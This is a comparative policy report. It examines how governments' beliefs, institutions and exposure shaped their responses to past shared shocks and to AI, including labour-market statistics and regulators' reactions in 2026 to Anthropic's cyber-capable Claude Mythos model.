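Governments that disagree about AI and jobs often cite the same statistics. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (2026) compiles many of them. It draws on an International Monetary Fund (IMF) index that estimates how many people have jobs whose tasks AI could affect, and separates workers AI is more likely to assist from those it is more likely to replace.

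| | AI likely to assist | AI more likely to replace | Little exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| United States | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Average of advanced economies | 26% | 32% | 42% |

A British minister can use this table to predict either a boom or a crisis. Britain has a larger share of workers in jobs that AI could affect than the average rich country does, but the entire difference comes from jobs where AI would probably assist workers. The index describes what AI could do, not how employers have used it.

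Hiring data seem more worrying. Between 2022 and 2025, British job adverts fell by 38% in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 21% in the least exposed. The most exposed occupations therefore had about a fifth fewer adverts than if they had followed the trend of the least exposed. Someone who thinks AI is removing jobs will attribute that difference to AI. Researchers at the Yale Budget Lab suggest that rising interest rates could explain similar American figures. Rates began to rise before the public had generative AI, and the increases most affected finance, information and professional services, which are also the industries most exposed to AI.

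Another British analysis does not fit the belief about clerical jobs well. It linked exposure to AI with fewer job adverts from about seven months after ChatGPT's release, but the decline was concentrated in well-paid occupations, and adverts returned to their earlier level after around 20 months.

The evidence for an effect of AI is stronger for young workers. An American study of payroll records found that employment of early-career workers had fallen by 13% in occupations highly exposed to AI, while it held steady or grew in less exposed ones. At the Senate hearing in July 2026, the economist Liya Palagashvili said such data looked more like slower hiring than layoffs, and that part of the slowdown may have begun before the main generative AI models appeared. The distinction matters for policy because unemployment insurance usually covers people who have lost a job, and not graduates who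 have yet to find one.

Danish researchers with detailed records of individual workers found no measurable effect of AI on earnings or hours, even among daily users. This is probably the best evidence in the British assessment, because it measures use of AI, not just exposure to it. But like most of the assessment's figures, it dates from 2025 or earlier, and AI systems have improved a great deal since then.

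Chinese statistics are as open to interpretation. Chan and Fu (2026), in *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*, report urban unemployment of around 5%, and roughly three times that among people aged 16 to 24 who are not students. They also report that Chinese technology companies have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. But youth unemployment had already passed 21% in June 2023, when few Chinese companies used generative AI, although that figure came from an older method that included students. A slow economy and a long property slump could explain much of the youth unemployment.

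Xinhua cites a more positive figure, a 789% rise in new AI-related adverts on one recruitment platform. Without the starting number, we can infer almost nothing about employment from this. If there had been 10,000 such adverts the year before, there would now be about 89,000, in a country with more than 700 million workers.

### Labour institutions as a rival explanation

Perhaps beliefs about AI matter less than the strength of unions, the welfare system and the powers that labour ministries already have. The German and American governments both talk mostly about changing skills, and neither has based its policy on an expectation of mass unemployment, yet their labour institutions are very different. Many German companies have works councils with legal rights to information and consultation. American companies have no equivalent, and only about one American employee in ten belongs to a union.

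The two bodies differ as this explanation predicts. Germany's union federation has worked with the observatory, and the ministry department that contains it ran a joint group on algorithmic management with the metalworkers' union, IG Metall. The department also took part in the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and drafted a law on employ

ees' data. None of the American hub's 41 partners is a union, although Stockton called unions a "really important stakeholder". The German retraining allowance also reflects this tradition, because most employers can use it only if they have an agreement with a union or their works council.

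Still, strong labour institutions don't guarantee new rights. The German data law had not reached parliament when the governing coalition collapsed in November 2024. The comparison is also imperfect because the two governments' expectations were similar but not identical. A shortage of skilled workers made German officials more willing to welcome AI.

British unions have had some access to government but less success. Mike Clancy, who leads the union Prospect, joined the Future of Work Unit's advisory panel (Bectu, *Government appoints Mike Clancy to new AI and future of work panel*, 2026). The Trades Union Congress has asked for more generous social security for people facing redundancy (Ali, *Artificial intelligence needs to be one of Burnham's biggest priorities*, 2026). So far the government has mainly offered research and courses. Ali also cites an interview in which Kanishka Narayan,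 the AI minister, promised regulation and other measures against "material risks" to jobs and national security, which would be a larger change if it happens.

China is the hardest case to explain by union strength. The Communist Party controls the only legal union federation, yet Chinese officials have gone further than officials in the other countries in asking companies to limit the pace of AI. The party's existing power to steer investment and pressure state-owned companies explains these requests much better than union strength does, and so does its belief that mass unemployment threatens social stability.

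Existing employment law can also protect workers before policymakers form a view of AI. In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities publicised a case in which arbitrators ruled that a company had unlawfully dismissed a map-data worker after switching to AI. The arbitrators applied ordinary labour law and found that the company's decision to automate was not a major change in circumstances beyond its control.

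Policymakers' beliefs about AI and jobs are harder to infer from institutions in countries with strong welfare systems. An insured Danish worker who loses a job, whether to AI or a bankruptcy, can receive up to 90% of previous pay for up to two years, subject to a fairly low cap. A Danish minister who expects severe job losses from AI could therefore see no need for a new institution, while an American minister with the same expectation would have far more to build.

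## How states answered earlier shared shocks

A shared external shock is an event outside a country's control that hits several countries at about the same time. If their governments respond differently, the shock alone cannot explain why. Political scientists have long used this reasoning to study depressions, oil crises and epidemics. It also applies to AI, since Danish and American policymakers face much the same systems, yet Denmark already has generous help for displaced workers and the United States has little.

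### The method and its main weakness

*Politics in Hard Times* (Gourevitch, 1986) compares how Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and the United States made economic policy in three international crises. During the first, from 1873 to 1896, prices fell for years. Germany protected its farmers and heavy industry with tariffs, while Britain kept free trade. It helps to compare more than two countries here, because Britain and Germany alone might suggest that the tariffs were due to Germany's powerful state, which favoured the protectionists. France was then a rather weak republic, Sweden had no comparable army or bureaucracy, and the American state was different again, yet all three adopted tariffs too. Gourevitch concludes that economic interests best explain the policies chosen in this crisis, since Britain was the only one of the five where the groups that gained from open trade were strong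 enough to win.

Crises are also useful to study because they require a response within a few years, while state structures change slowly, as Ikenberry (1986) points out in *The irony of state strength*. Researchers can therefore be fairly confident that the structures shaped the response and not the reverse.

The main weakness of such comparisons is that a shock rarely hits every country equally hard. Between 1929 and 1933, output fell by more than a quarter in the United States, but by about 6% in Britain and a broadly similar amount in Sweden. If Americans experimented more boldly than the British, they may have done so because they were more desperate. Comparing Britain with Sweden largely avoids this problem, but it leaves only two countries, which differ in many other ways.

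Exposure can also result from earlier policy. A country comes to depend on imported oil partly through its decisions about coal, cars and power stations. Researchers who treat that dependence as bad luck may miss the influence of the beliefs behind those decisions.

### The Depression

According to Gourevitch's *Breaking with orthodoxy* (1984), the five countries he studied all first responded to the Depression with deflation, cutting public spending and wages in the hope that lower costs would revive business. All five soon gave it up, but they did not all replace it with the same policy.

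Weir and Skocpol (1985), in *State Structures and the Possibilities for “Keynesian” Responses to the Great Depression*, ask why Sweden, Britain and the United States differed in their use of Keynesian policy, which meant borrowing to spend during a slump. Bengtsson (2015), in *Keynesianism i Storbritannien, USA och Sverige på 1930-talet*, sets out their answer in detail. Sweden adopted "social Keynesianism", which combined public spending with social reform. The United States eventually adopted a "commercial" version that relied more on tax cuts and consumer demand. Britain, where Keynes worked, had no Keynesian policy until the Second World War.

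Weir and Skocpol consider three existing explanations inadequate. The explanation based on working-class strength fails because Britain had strong unions and a well-organised Labour Party. They think coalitions of economic interests matter, but less than the civil service. The mere existence of an idea explains little, since Britain had the idea of borrowing to fund public works as early as 1929, when the Liberal Party campaigned on it with Keynes's support.

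Their own explanation starts with what each state already did for the unemployed. Britain had introduced unemployment insurance in 1911, so Labour spent the 1920s fighting over benefits, and in 1931 a Labour government broke up over a plan to cut them. Sweden had no national unemployment insurance. A state commission put unemployed people to work at low wages, and the Social Democrats demanded public works at union rates instead. This demand left the Swedish party better prepared for Keynesian policy, because politicians could justify borrowing for useful roads and buildings more easily than for benefits.

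Weir and Skocpol also ask whether economists with new ideas could reach policymakers. In Sweden, experts, civil servants and party politicians had long worked together on official inquiries. One of these, on unemployment, let the Social Democrat Ernst Wigforss work out the new policy before he became finance minister in 1932. Neither the closed British Treasury nor the fast-changing American agencies gave economists with new ideas such lasting access.

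In *Bringing the State Back In*, Skocpol describes research with Kenneth Finegold that found the Department of Agriculture to be "an island of state strength in an ocean of weakness" within the fragmented American state. The department had experts and planning experience, so it could design farm policies instead of simply adopting the farm lobby's demands. Those policies then strengthened one lobby, the American Farm Bureau Federation, which dominated farm policy after 1936. State capacity can differ greatly between policy areas in one country, and a capable agency can strengthen an interest group that later restricts it.

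Weir and Skocpol's account warrants caution. They worked from other historians' research, and they concede that most economists credit Sweden's recovery more to devaluation than to deficit spending. They also argue that "Keynesianism" was partly a label applied afterwards. Swedish economists had reached similar conclusions without Keynes's theory, so the three countries did not simply accept or reject a single doctrine.

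Gourevitch puts more weight on a bargain between interests. In 1933 the Swedish Social Democrats agreed to support farm prices in return for the Agrarian Party's support for aid to the unemployed. Weir and Skocpol accept that the new policy needed this "cow trade", but say that Sweden's way of making policy made the bargain possible. There is only one successful bargain to study, so it is hard to say whether the bargain or the way of making policy mattered more.

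Beliefs shaped policy more than Weir and Skocpol allow. Gourevitch notes that the British and German labour parties rejected deficit-financed public works that the unions themselves had proposed. The interests of the parties' voters do not easily explain that. Philip Snowden, Labour's chancellor until 1931, had believed firmly in balanced budgets long before the slump, and the Treasury only reinforced this view. Marxist Sociology Blog's *Ideas and Family Ties* (2022), a summary of research on English-speaking countries, gives more weight to the ideas of ruling parties than to institutions or interests. But it also describes how circumstances limited New Zealand's Labour Party, which could not follow the American or Swedish path because the economy depended overwhelmingly on livestock farming. The party instead tried to build up industries to replace imports.

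Britain and Sweden suffered about equally, so beliefs explain a good deal of what their party leaders wanted. State structures and older policies better explain why the Swedish leaders had a workable plan ready when they took office.

### The oil shocks

Oil prices, adjusted for inflation, rose by more than 500% in seven years during the 1970s. Ikenberry compares how France, West Germany, Japan and the United States adjusted. The problem was harder to define than an invasion. Officials could treat expensive oil as a matter of energy security, economic adjustment or industrial competitiveness, with a different remedy for each.

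States differed widely in their exposure to the oil shock. Japan imported almost all its oil, which supplied about three-quarters of its energy. West Germany had large coal reserves, and the United States still produced roughly two-thirds of the oil it used. But France and Japan were both highly exposed and adjusted differently, so dependence on imports can't fully explain how states responded.

The French government built nuclear power stations. It owned the electricity company, could direct credit towards projects it favoured, and employed an elite corps of engineers who moved between the ministries and state companies. In 1974 it ordered 13 large reactors within two years, and by the mid-1980s nuclear power supplied more than half of the country's electricity. Japanese officials also steered industry, but they had to negotiate with private banks, companies and politicians. The West German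 government relied mostly on higher prices to get companies and households to use less oil.

The American government attempted several energy policies that it could not carry out. *Market solutions for state problems*, Ikenberry's 1988 article on the American case, first describes a failed attempt to unite the oil-importing countries in a "consumer cartel". President Ford then proposed a $100 billion agency to finance energy projects, but Congress did not approve it. President Carter proposed a tax to bring domestic oil up to the world price, and the Senate rejected it. Meanwhile, price controls dating from Nixon's 1971 campaign against inflation held down the price of American oil. They protected consumers but encouraged them to burn more oil, much of it imported.

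In April 1979 President Carter announced that oil price controls would end. Existing law let him phase them out without a new vote in Congress, and the change required no new agency or budget. It was one of the few policies available to him that the American state could carry out.

Ikenberry uses this comparison to argue that a state's strength also includes its freedom to choose, meaning its ability to refuse or withdraw help, or to leave a task to the market. Other scholars had tended to call a state strong if it had many means of intervening in the economy. Skocpol summarises one example, a comparison by Peter Katzenstein in which the French and Japanese governments could act on particular industries while the British and American ones relied on general measures such as taxes and interest rates.

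Intervening can itself reduce this freedom. Consumers will punish a government that stops controlling a price, and a government that runs an industry takes the blame when the industry fails. Ikenberry quotes a British civil servant's remark that as intervention expands, "the power of the Government … actually diminishes" compared with its responsibilities. So a state that does a great deal may look strong but have little room to change course. Sometimes a seemingly weak state can get what it wants by giving up a control.

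The French programme supports both halves of the argument. It cut oil use faster than almost anything the Americans tried, but the state electricity company kept building until it had more capacity than the country needed. The American government made a similar mistake and achieved less. In 1980 Congress created a Synthetic Fuels Corporation to bring production to 2 million barrels a day by 1992. Oil prices fell, companies abandoned their projects, and Congress closed the corporation within six years.

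Ikenberry used interviews and original documents for the United States but relied on English-language secondary sources for the other three countries. *Reasons of State* (Ikenberry, 1988) expanded the American case into a book about the state's capacities and limits, so the fullest evidence is still about the United States. Ikenberry also assumes that officials wanted to serve the national interest as they understood it, and does not test where that understanding came from.

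That assumption allows beliefs some influence. By the time Charles Schultze was Carter's chief economist, he had argued in print for using markets to achieve public goals. Views like his probably made ending price controls more attractive. But American officials turned to the market only after they had tried a cartel, an agency and a tax, which suggests that the limits on what they could do mattered more than their beliefs. Beliefs seem to have influenced which of the available tools a government preferred much more than which tools were available.

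### Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and three reactor cores melted. Germany and Britain received no dangerous fallout, and neither country's reactors faced a comparable tsunami. Both governments received the same news, so comparing their responses is an unusually fair way to see how governments judge risk.

Fukushima was significant but not overwhelming evidence about the risk of nuclear accidents. By 2011, the world's commercial reactors had operated for about 14,000 reactor-years. If we count Three Mile Island and Chernobyl as the earlier core-melt accidents, the rate before Fukushima was one every 7,000 reactor-years. Fukushima raised it to one in about 4,700. For Germany's 17 reactors, the crude estimate rises from one accident in about 410 years to one in about 275. A government can't decide from these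 figures alone whether to accept the risk.

Chancellor Angela Merkel's government had extended the lives of Germany's reactors only months before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Within days of the accident, it ordered the oldest reactors to shut for three months. Merkel appointed an ethics commission, which recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade, and at the end of June parliament voted to close every reactor by 2022, though the last three ran until April 2023. Merkel told parliament that she had previously accepted the remaining risk because she believed an accident would not happen in a technologically advanced country with high safety standards, a description that also fit Japan.

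The British energy secretary, Chris Huhne, had opposed new reactors before taking office. He asked the chief nuclear inspector, Mike Weightman, to review the 2011 Fukushima accident, and Weightman found no reason to curtail the use of British plants. In July the government confirmed eight sites for possible new plants. *The Guardian* reported that British officials had contacted nuclear companies within days of the accident to coordinate a public response, so industry had some influence. The government also needed to replace ageing power stations and cut carbon emissions.

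State capacity cannot explain the difference, because both governments could have closed or kept their reactors. Industry interests cannot explain the German decision either, because the electricity companies fought it in court. In 2021 the government agreed to pay them about €2.4 billion.

It is less clear whose beliefs drove Germany's decision. The country had had an anti-nuclear movement since the 1970s, and in 2002 an earlier government had passed a law to phase out the reactors. Merkel's party also faced an important state election in Baden-Württemberg two weeks after the accident, which it lost to a coalition led by the Greens. Merkel may have changed her mind about nuclear power, or she may have recognised that voters had never shared her confidence in it. In either case, a judgement of risk explains the decision better than exposure or capacity does, but that judgement was Merkel's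 own only if she had changed her mind.

Japan, where the Fukushima accident happened, based its institutional response on a diagnosis of what had gone wrong. The old nuclear safety agency belonged to the industry ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. A parliamentary commission blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's operator. In September 2012 Japan opened a Nuclear Regulation Authority attached to the environment ministry, with independent commissioners and the power to keep reactors closed. Many of its staff came from the old agency, but it used that power in 2024, when it refused to let the Tsuruga 2 reactor restart because of a possible active fault beneath it.

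In Japan, the way politicians defined the problem quite directly shaped the new institution's place in government and its powers. If they had blamed only the size of the wave, they could have built higher sea walls and kept the regulator. But the view that the regulator was also at fault gained enough support only after a disaster at home. The new authority survived a change of government in December 2012 that brought back a party much friendlier to nuclear power.

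### The pandemic

COVID-19 reached almost every country within a few months. The Comparative Covid Response project, led by Sheila Jasanoff of Harvard and Stephen Hilgartner of Cornell, compared how governments dealt with it. Its interim report of January 2021 covered 16 countries and looked at public health, the economy and politics together. The researchers sorted responses into control, consensus and chaos, with Taiwan, Germany and the United States as the respective leading examples.

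Researchers found that formal preparedness was a poor guide to how countries fared in the Covid-19 pandemic. In 2019 an international index of health security ranked the United States first and Britain second, yet both had very high death rates in the pandemic's first year. The researchers put more weight on how each country's citizens, experts and officials already dealt with one another. In the United States, people who distrusted the federal government or the other party disputed the public health advice itself, and more scientific information did not settle the dispute.

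This explanation is partly circular, because it is easy to call a country's politics chaotic once its response has gone badly. The report also came early, and Germany's consensus weakened as the pandemic went on. The American government, despite the chaos, had financed vaccines with remarkable speed. The American case fits a point Skocpol takes from Stephen Krasner, that a state may be effective in one policy area and weak in another.

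Beliefs about the kind of threat probably mattered most in the first weeks. Taiwan had suffered from SARS, a related virus, in 2003 and had set up a central command for epidemics. On 31 December 2019, Taiwan began checking passengers from Wuhan. British plans assumed an influenza pandemic, which officials expected to manage rather than stop. Britain's public inquiry concluded in 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. But Taiwan's belief came from its exposure to SARS, and by 2020 the command centre was part of its capacity, so belief, exposure and capacity can't be fully separated as explanations.

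Politicians' beliefs alone don't easily explain Sweden's response to COVID-19. Sweden kept primary schools and most businesses open, largely on the advice of its Public Health Agency. Swedish agencies are unusually independent of ministers, and the constitution provides no general emergency powers in peacetime, so a minister who wanted a strict lockdown in March 2020 would have needed new legal powers first. Weir and Skocpol credit Sweden's early Keynesian policy to the same tradition of strong central agencies, which left experts in charge again during the pandemic, with much more disputed results.

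Policymakers' beliefs explain part of the timing of states' early responses and rather little of the later differences between states, once exposure, geography and existing agencies are taken into account. Beliefs had even less lasting effect on some institutions. For example, the US Congress created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness in 2022, but by 2025 it reportedly had almost no staff.

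### Is AI a shock of this kind?

AI differs from these events in ways that matter for the method.

| Shock | When governments noticed | Main disagreement | Who could influence the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | Over months | Remedies | No single government |
| Oil prices, 1973–74 | Within days | How to adjust | Oil exporters |
| Fukushima | Within hours | Whether it could happen elsewhere | Japan's government and the plant's operator |
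| COVID-19 | Over weeks | How severe it was and how to stop it | Each government, in part |
| AI | Over years, with no agreed starting date | Size, danger and speed | A few companies and the governments that host them |

AI's gradual arrival makes it hard to say what counts as a response. Canada's 2017 strategy, Britain's 2023 institute and Burnham's 2026 cabinet committee responded to quite different technologies. Governments also had nearly ten years to copy one another, so their decisions are not independent responses to the same shock. Ministers who had to react to Fukushima within days had far less time to imitate other governments.

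Governments are partly responding to forecasts, because the size of the change AI will bring is still in dispute. Merkel revised her view of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, which nobody denied. A minister who fears losing control of AI must act before it happens or not at all, and a colleague can reasonably reply that it may never happen. Beliefs will therefore probably have more influence over AI policy than they had in the earlier cases. Their influence will also be harder to measure, because researchers can't compare each forecast with an event that all the governments experienced.

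The largest difference between AI and these earlier shocks is how unequally countries are exposed to it. *Will AI Produce the Next Great Divergence?* (Nagar and Eaves, 2026) reports that the United States and China have more than 80% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, while 2.2 billion people have no internet access. For most countries, AI resembles imported oil because foreigners decide what they can buy and on what terms. AI isn't an external shock for the American government, which can subsidise, restrict or delay the technology and is lobbied by the companies that produce it.

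A comparison between American and Kenyan institutions would confuse the effect of beliefs with the effect of making AI rather than importing it. It is fairer to compare countries in similar positions, such as Britain, France and Canada, which all have research strengths but depend heavily on American models and chips. Researchers can also study a narrower event, such as the arrival of Claude Mythos in 2026, which had a specific date and required many governments to react to the same model within weeks.

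### AI as a critical juncture

Nagar and Eaves make the stronger claim that AI is a critical juncture, a moment when small differences between institutions lead to lasting divergence. Their main example, the Black Death, comes from Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's *Why Nations Fail*. The plague killed 30 to 50% of Europe's population in the fourteenth century, which made labour scarce and pushed up wages. In Western Europe workers gained power and feudalism weakened, but in Eastern Europe lords held wages down and serfdom grew stronger.

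They give four reasons to expect something similar from AI. It affects many sectors in different ways, it develops faster than law, and access to it is very unequal. Policymakers also disagree much more about what AI is than they did about COVID-19, so they will build different institutions.

Speed is the most persuasive of these. Nagar and Eaves cite an estimate by the research group METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, the length grows about elevenfold in the two years a government might need to pass a law. Until a new law passes, old laws apply by default. In a 2024 study that Nagar and Eaves describe, an American platform removed deepfake images reported as copyright infringement but left up those reported as privacy violations. It did so because American law had strong rules only for copyright, though those rules weren't designed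 to deal with deepfakes.

Unequal access to computing power fits the argument less well. A critical juncture is supposed to magnify small differences, but the gap between the United States and most African countries is already huge, and it would produce different institutions even if AI were an ordinary technology.

Nagar and Eaves's point about beliefs is the most relevant to this report, but also the least well supported. They attribute the United Arab Emirates' appointment of the world's first AI minister to optimism, and Britain's AI Security Institute to concern about harm. Both explanations are plausible, but they offer no separate evidence of what the decision-makers believed. The Emirates also had oil money and a need for other industries, and the British institute grew out of a taskforce whose aims included national capability as well as safety. Nagar and Eaves also overstate the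 contrast with COVID-19. Governments agreed that it was an infectious disease, but Brazil's president called it a "little flu", and British and Taiwanese officials prepared for different kinds of epidemic.

The plague is a less tidy example than their summary suggests. They write that Western lords did not cap wages, but England's rulers tried to in 1349 and again in 1351, and could not enforce the limits for long. The difference between East and West therefore lay partly in what lords could do rather than in what they wanted. Serfdom in Eastern Europe also took generations to become entrenched, so contemporaries would have had trouble recognising the turning point.

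The Depression is another reason for doubt. In Gourevitch's account, the five countries diverged sharply in the 1930s but converged after 1945 on a mixture of markets, welfare and economic management. The postwar governments of Sweden and the United States, though often contrasted, resembled each other far more than they resembled their own predecessors before 1929. But this convergence required a world war and, in Germany, foreign occupation, so it is no assurance that differences over AI would fade peacefully.

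Nagar and Eaves write that AI will "certainly" be a critical juncture if models continue to improve as fast as they have. They expect national institutions to diverge much less if AI develops slowly and spreads widely. Their forecast therefore seems conditional, with institutions diverging more the faster AI advances and the fewer countries control it. Recent progress suggests that AI will keep advancing quickly. It is less certain that only a few countries will control it, because Chinese companies release powerful models that anyone can download.

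So far, institutions have mostly changed in smaller steps. The political scientists Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen describe how a government can transform an institution gradually, by adding new rules to old ones or by giving an existing body a new purpose. European legislators did the first when they added duties for general-purpose models to a product safety law. The Trump administration did the second when it kept Biden's testing office and redirected it towards industry and competition with China. The EU's AI Act is the best candidate for a lasting divergence, since the United States has no similar law. But legislators could weaken it by amendment, and its main rules are only a few years old, whereas Acemoglu and Robinson had six centuries of hindsight when they chose the Black Death as an example.

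## How governments reacted to Claude Mythos in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software better than all but the most skilled people. The company withheld it from the public and gave access to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain important software, so they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's announcement of the programme, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

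Britain's AI Security Institute ran its own tests of the Claude Mythos preview in April. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

The reactions of seven governments to this shared shock can help test the explanations for AI institutions.

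### The first reactions

| Government | Main dates in 2026 | How officials defined the problem | Who led | Anything permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7 April | Cyber risk to banks | Treasury and Federal Reserve | Not from the meeting itself |
| Canada | April | Faster attacks on banks and insurers | Bank regulator | No |
| South Korea | 13 April to 25 May | Cyberattacks, and security rules that slow the defence | Several bodies, each for its own field | A research body and a support centre, both planned |
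| European Union | 17 April | A developer's duty to assess and reduce risks | European Commission | No, it relied on existing law |
| Japan | 24 April and 14 May | A threat to confidence in the financial system | Financial regulator | A working group with no fixed end |
| Britain | Mid-April and 15 May | Cyber resilience of financial firms | Bank of England, Financial Conduct Authority and Treasury | No |
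| China | 16 June | Financial risk, at a university seminar | No government body in public | Nothing announced |

American officials moved first. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, met the heads of large banks on the day of the announcement to make sure they knew about the risk and were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) relied on unnamed sources, but Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reports that the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett soon confirmed the meeting on television. Anthropic had already been discussing the model with officials, and many of the bankers were in Washington for another event, so the speed of the meeting is weaker evidence of American alarm than it might seem.

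Britain, Canada and the European Union mostly applied rules they already had. In their joint statement of 15 May, the British authorities wrote that frontier models already exceeded what a skilled practitioner could achieve, faster and at lower cost. They told firms to fix weaknesses more quickly and ensure that boards understood the danger. But on the website of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the statement ends with a note that it is "not intended to introduce new expectations". The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) still read it as a clear signal of how the regulator would interpret the existing rules. Britain had already responded about a month earlier, when Financial News (2026) reported an emergency risk assessment of major financial institutions.

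Canada's central bank had brought the large lenders together by 13 April, according to The Star's *Bank of Canada, major lenders met on Anthropic AI cyber risk* (2026). Later that month the bank regulator, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), sent banks and insurers a bulletin that named Mythos. Regulators rarely name a product, as TNW's *Canada’s banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks* points out. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes frontier AI as "not a discrete or time-limited event", yet nearly all its advice refers to three guidelines OSFI published between 2022 and 2024. Officials can apparently believe that a threat has changed permanently and still think their existing rules cover it. In July, OSFI issued a second bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which again offered "sound practices"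 for banks and insurers.

The European Commission treated Mythos as a product whose developer had duties. On 17 April its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, noted that Anthropic had committed to the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. He said this obliged the company to address risks even from a service that "may or may not be offered in Europe", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Briefs EU Regulators on Mythos Cybersecurity Concerns*. The think tank CEPS (2026) agreed that Europe needed no new law, since existing law mostly covered the case.

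The Commission could not yet enforce the duty, because the AI Office could not use its powers to demand access to models or seek fines until 2 August, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. In May, Regnier said the Commission would make sure it got access after that date "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reports that four or five meetings had produced no access. At the end of May, officials planned a trip to San Francisco to request it in person, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026).

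### New bodies in Japan and South Korea

Japan's finance minister, Satsuki Katayama, met the central bank, the three largest banks and the Tokyo Stock Exchange on 24 April and set up a working group, which she described as a Japanese version of Project Glasswing for finance. Unlike Glasswing, which gave its members the model, the Japanese group was set up to share information and discuss responses. Okasaka (2026), in *Japan’s bank regulator sets up forum to counter Mythos-powered cyber threats*, reports that the group has 36 members and that the US government would contribute. The Financial Services Agency, Japan's financial regulator, runs the group. The member list in its *Working Group under the “Public-Private Coordination Meeting on Strengthening Cybersecurity Measures”* (2026) includes Anthropic's Japanese subsidiary and Japan's AI Safety Institute.

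The Financial Services Agency's transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki, Minister of Finance* (2026), is unusually good evidence of what a minister believed. Katayama called Mythos "a threat that is already upon us" and admitted that nobody yet knew what form the damage would take. Asked whether Japan would restrict such models, the minister doubted that anyone could, because a future system might be as freely available as the Linux operating system. Someone who holds that view will prefer faster repairs to controls on access. Katayama's belief about what governments can do seems to have mattered at least as much as any belief about how dangerous AI is.

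South Korea did the most of any government outside the United States. On 13 April its financial supervisor called in security staff from the main banks. On 15 or 16 April (reports differ), a new security committee under the National AI Strategy Committee opened its first regular meeting with an emergency review of Mythos. Digital Today reports that members wanted to connect the country's own foundation model project to its cyber defences. MLex's *South Korea weighs Claude Mythos threat, finance-software phaseout* (2026) adds that the committee discussed phasing out the security programs that Korean bank customers must install, which attackers could abuse.

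In May, South Korea's presidential office for national security divided responsibility for responding to AI hacking threats by sector. The science ministry was assigned companies, the intelligence service public bodies, and the defence ministry the armed forces. A joint team of technical experts was to share information about weaknesses (The Asia Business Daily's *National Security Office Holds Meeting to Review AI Hacking Threats*). The science ministry also met Anthropic and asked it to share its findings (The Asia Business Daily's *MSIT and Anthropic Discuss 'Mythos' Issues*).

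South Korea's financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission, made the most concrete changes. Korean financial companies have to keep their internal networks separate from the internet, which keeps some attackers out but makes it hard to use AI tools that run on another company's computers. The Financial Services Commission's *Network Separation Rules to be Eased in Financial Sector to Boost Innovation* (2026) describes one-year exemptions for defensive use, open to 49 large firms that pass a screening. It also announces a new research institution for AI security in finance and a centre to help firms that cannot cope alone. The regulator was already relaxing the separation rules and thought the pace too slow, so Mythos greatly strengthened its case for moving faster.

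In these cases, government bodies often defined the problem according to their existing responsibilities. This reverses a step in the causal chain that looked weak earlier, in which the problem definition decides which ministry takes charge. Katayama said the financial regulator was leading because the authorities who supervise finance were the ones raising the issue. In Seoul, each body described Mythos in terms of its own work. The financial regulator saw outdated network rules, the security office saw a gap in national defence, and the AI committee worried that poor security could keep South Korea from becoming a leading AI nation.

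### China's public silence

Chinese officials said very little in public about Mythos itself. The nearest thing to an official reaction was a seminar on 16 June, organised by a Tsinghua University centre and a finance forum, where nearly 100 people from regulators, banks, brokers and technology firms discussed the risk to finance (Trivium China's *Tsinghua and the regulators huddle over Mythos’ threat to finance* (2026)). In July a platform run by the industry ministry warned users about a possible security backdoor in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to MLex's *China cybersecurity unit warns against Anthropic's Claude Code* (2026). The warning concerned a different product, though the mood Mythos created may have influenced it.

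Analysts were more open. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* translates several Chinese commentaries, including one in which China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC argued that Chinese companies used much of the software in which Mythos had found flaws, but could not see the findings or the suggested fixes. A representative of a Chinese think tank reportedly asked Anthropic for access and got an immediate refusal (The European Conservative's *Anthropic Rejects Chinese Access to Restricted “Mythos” AI Model*, citing the *New York Times*).

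Beijing's silence about Claude Mythos is weak evidence that it was indifferent. President Xi Jinping was due in the United States on 24 September, and TNW reports that Beijing wanted a warm mood before the visit. If the government feared the model, it also had good reason not to reveal its own weaknesses.

### The cut-off in June

The second shock was a US government decision that affected America's allies as well as its rivals. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to approved partners for defensive work, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter that used export controls to bar every foreign national from using either model.

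The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the letter gave no details of the security concern.

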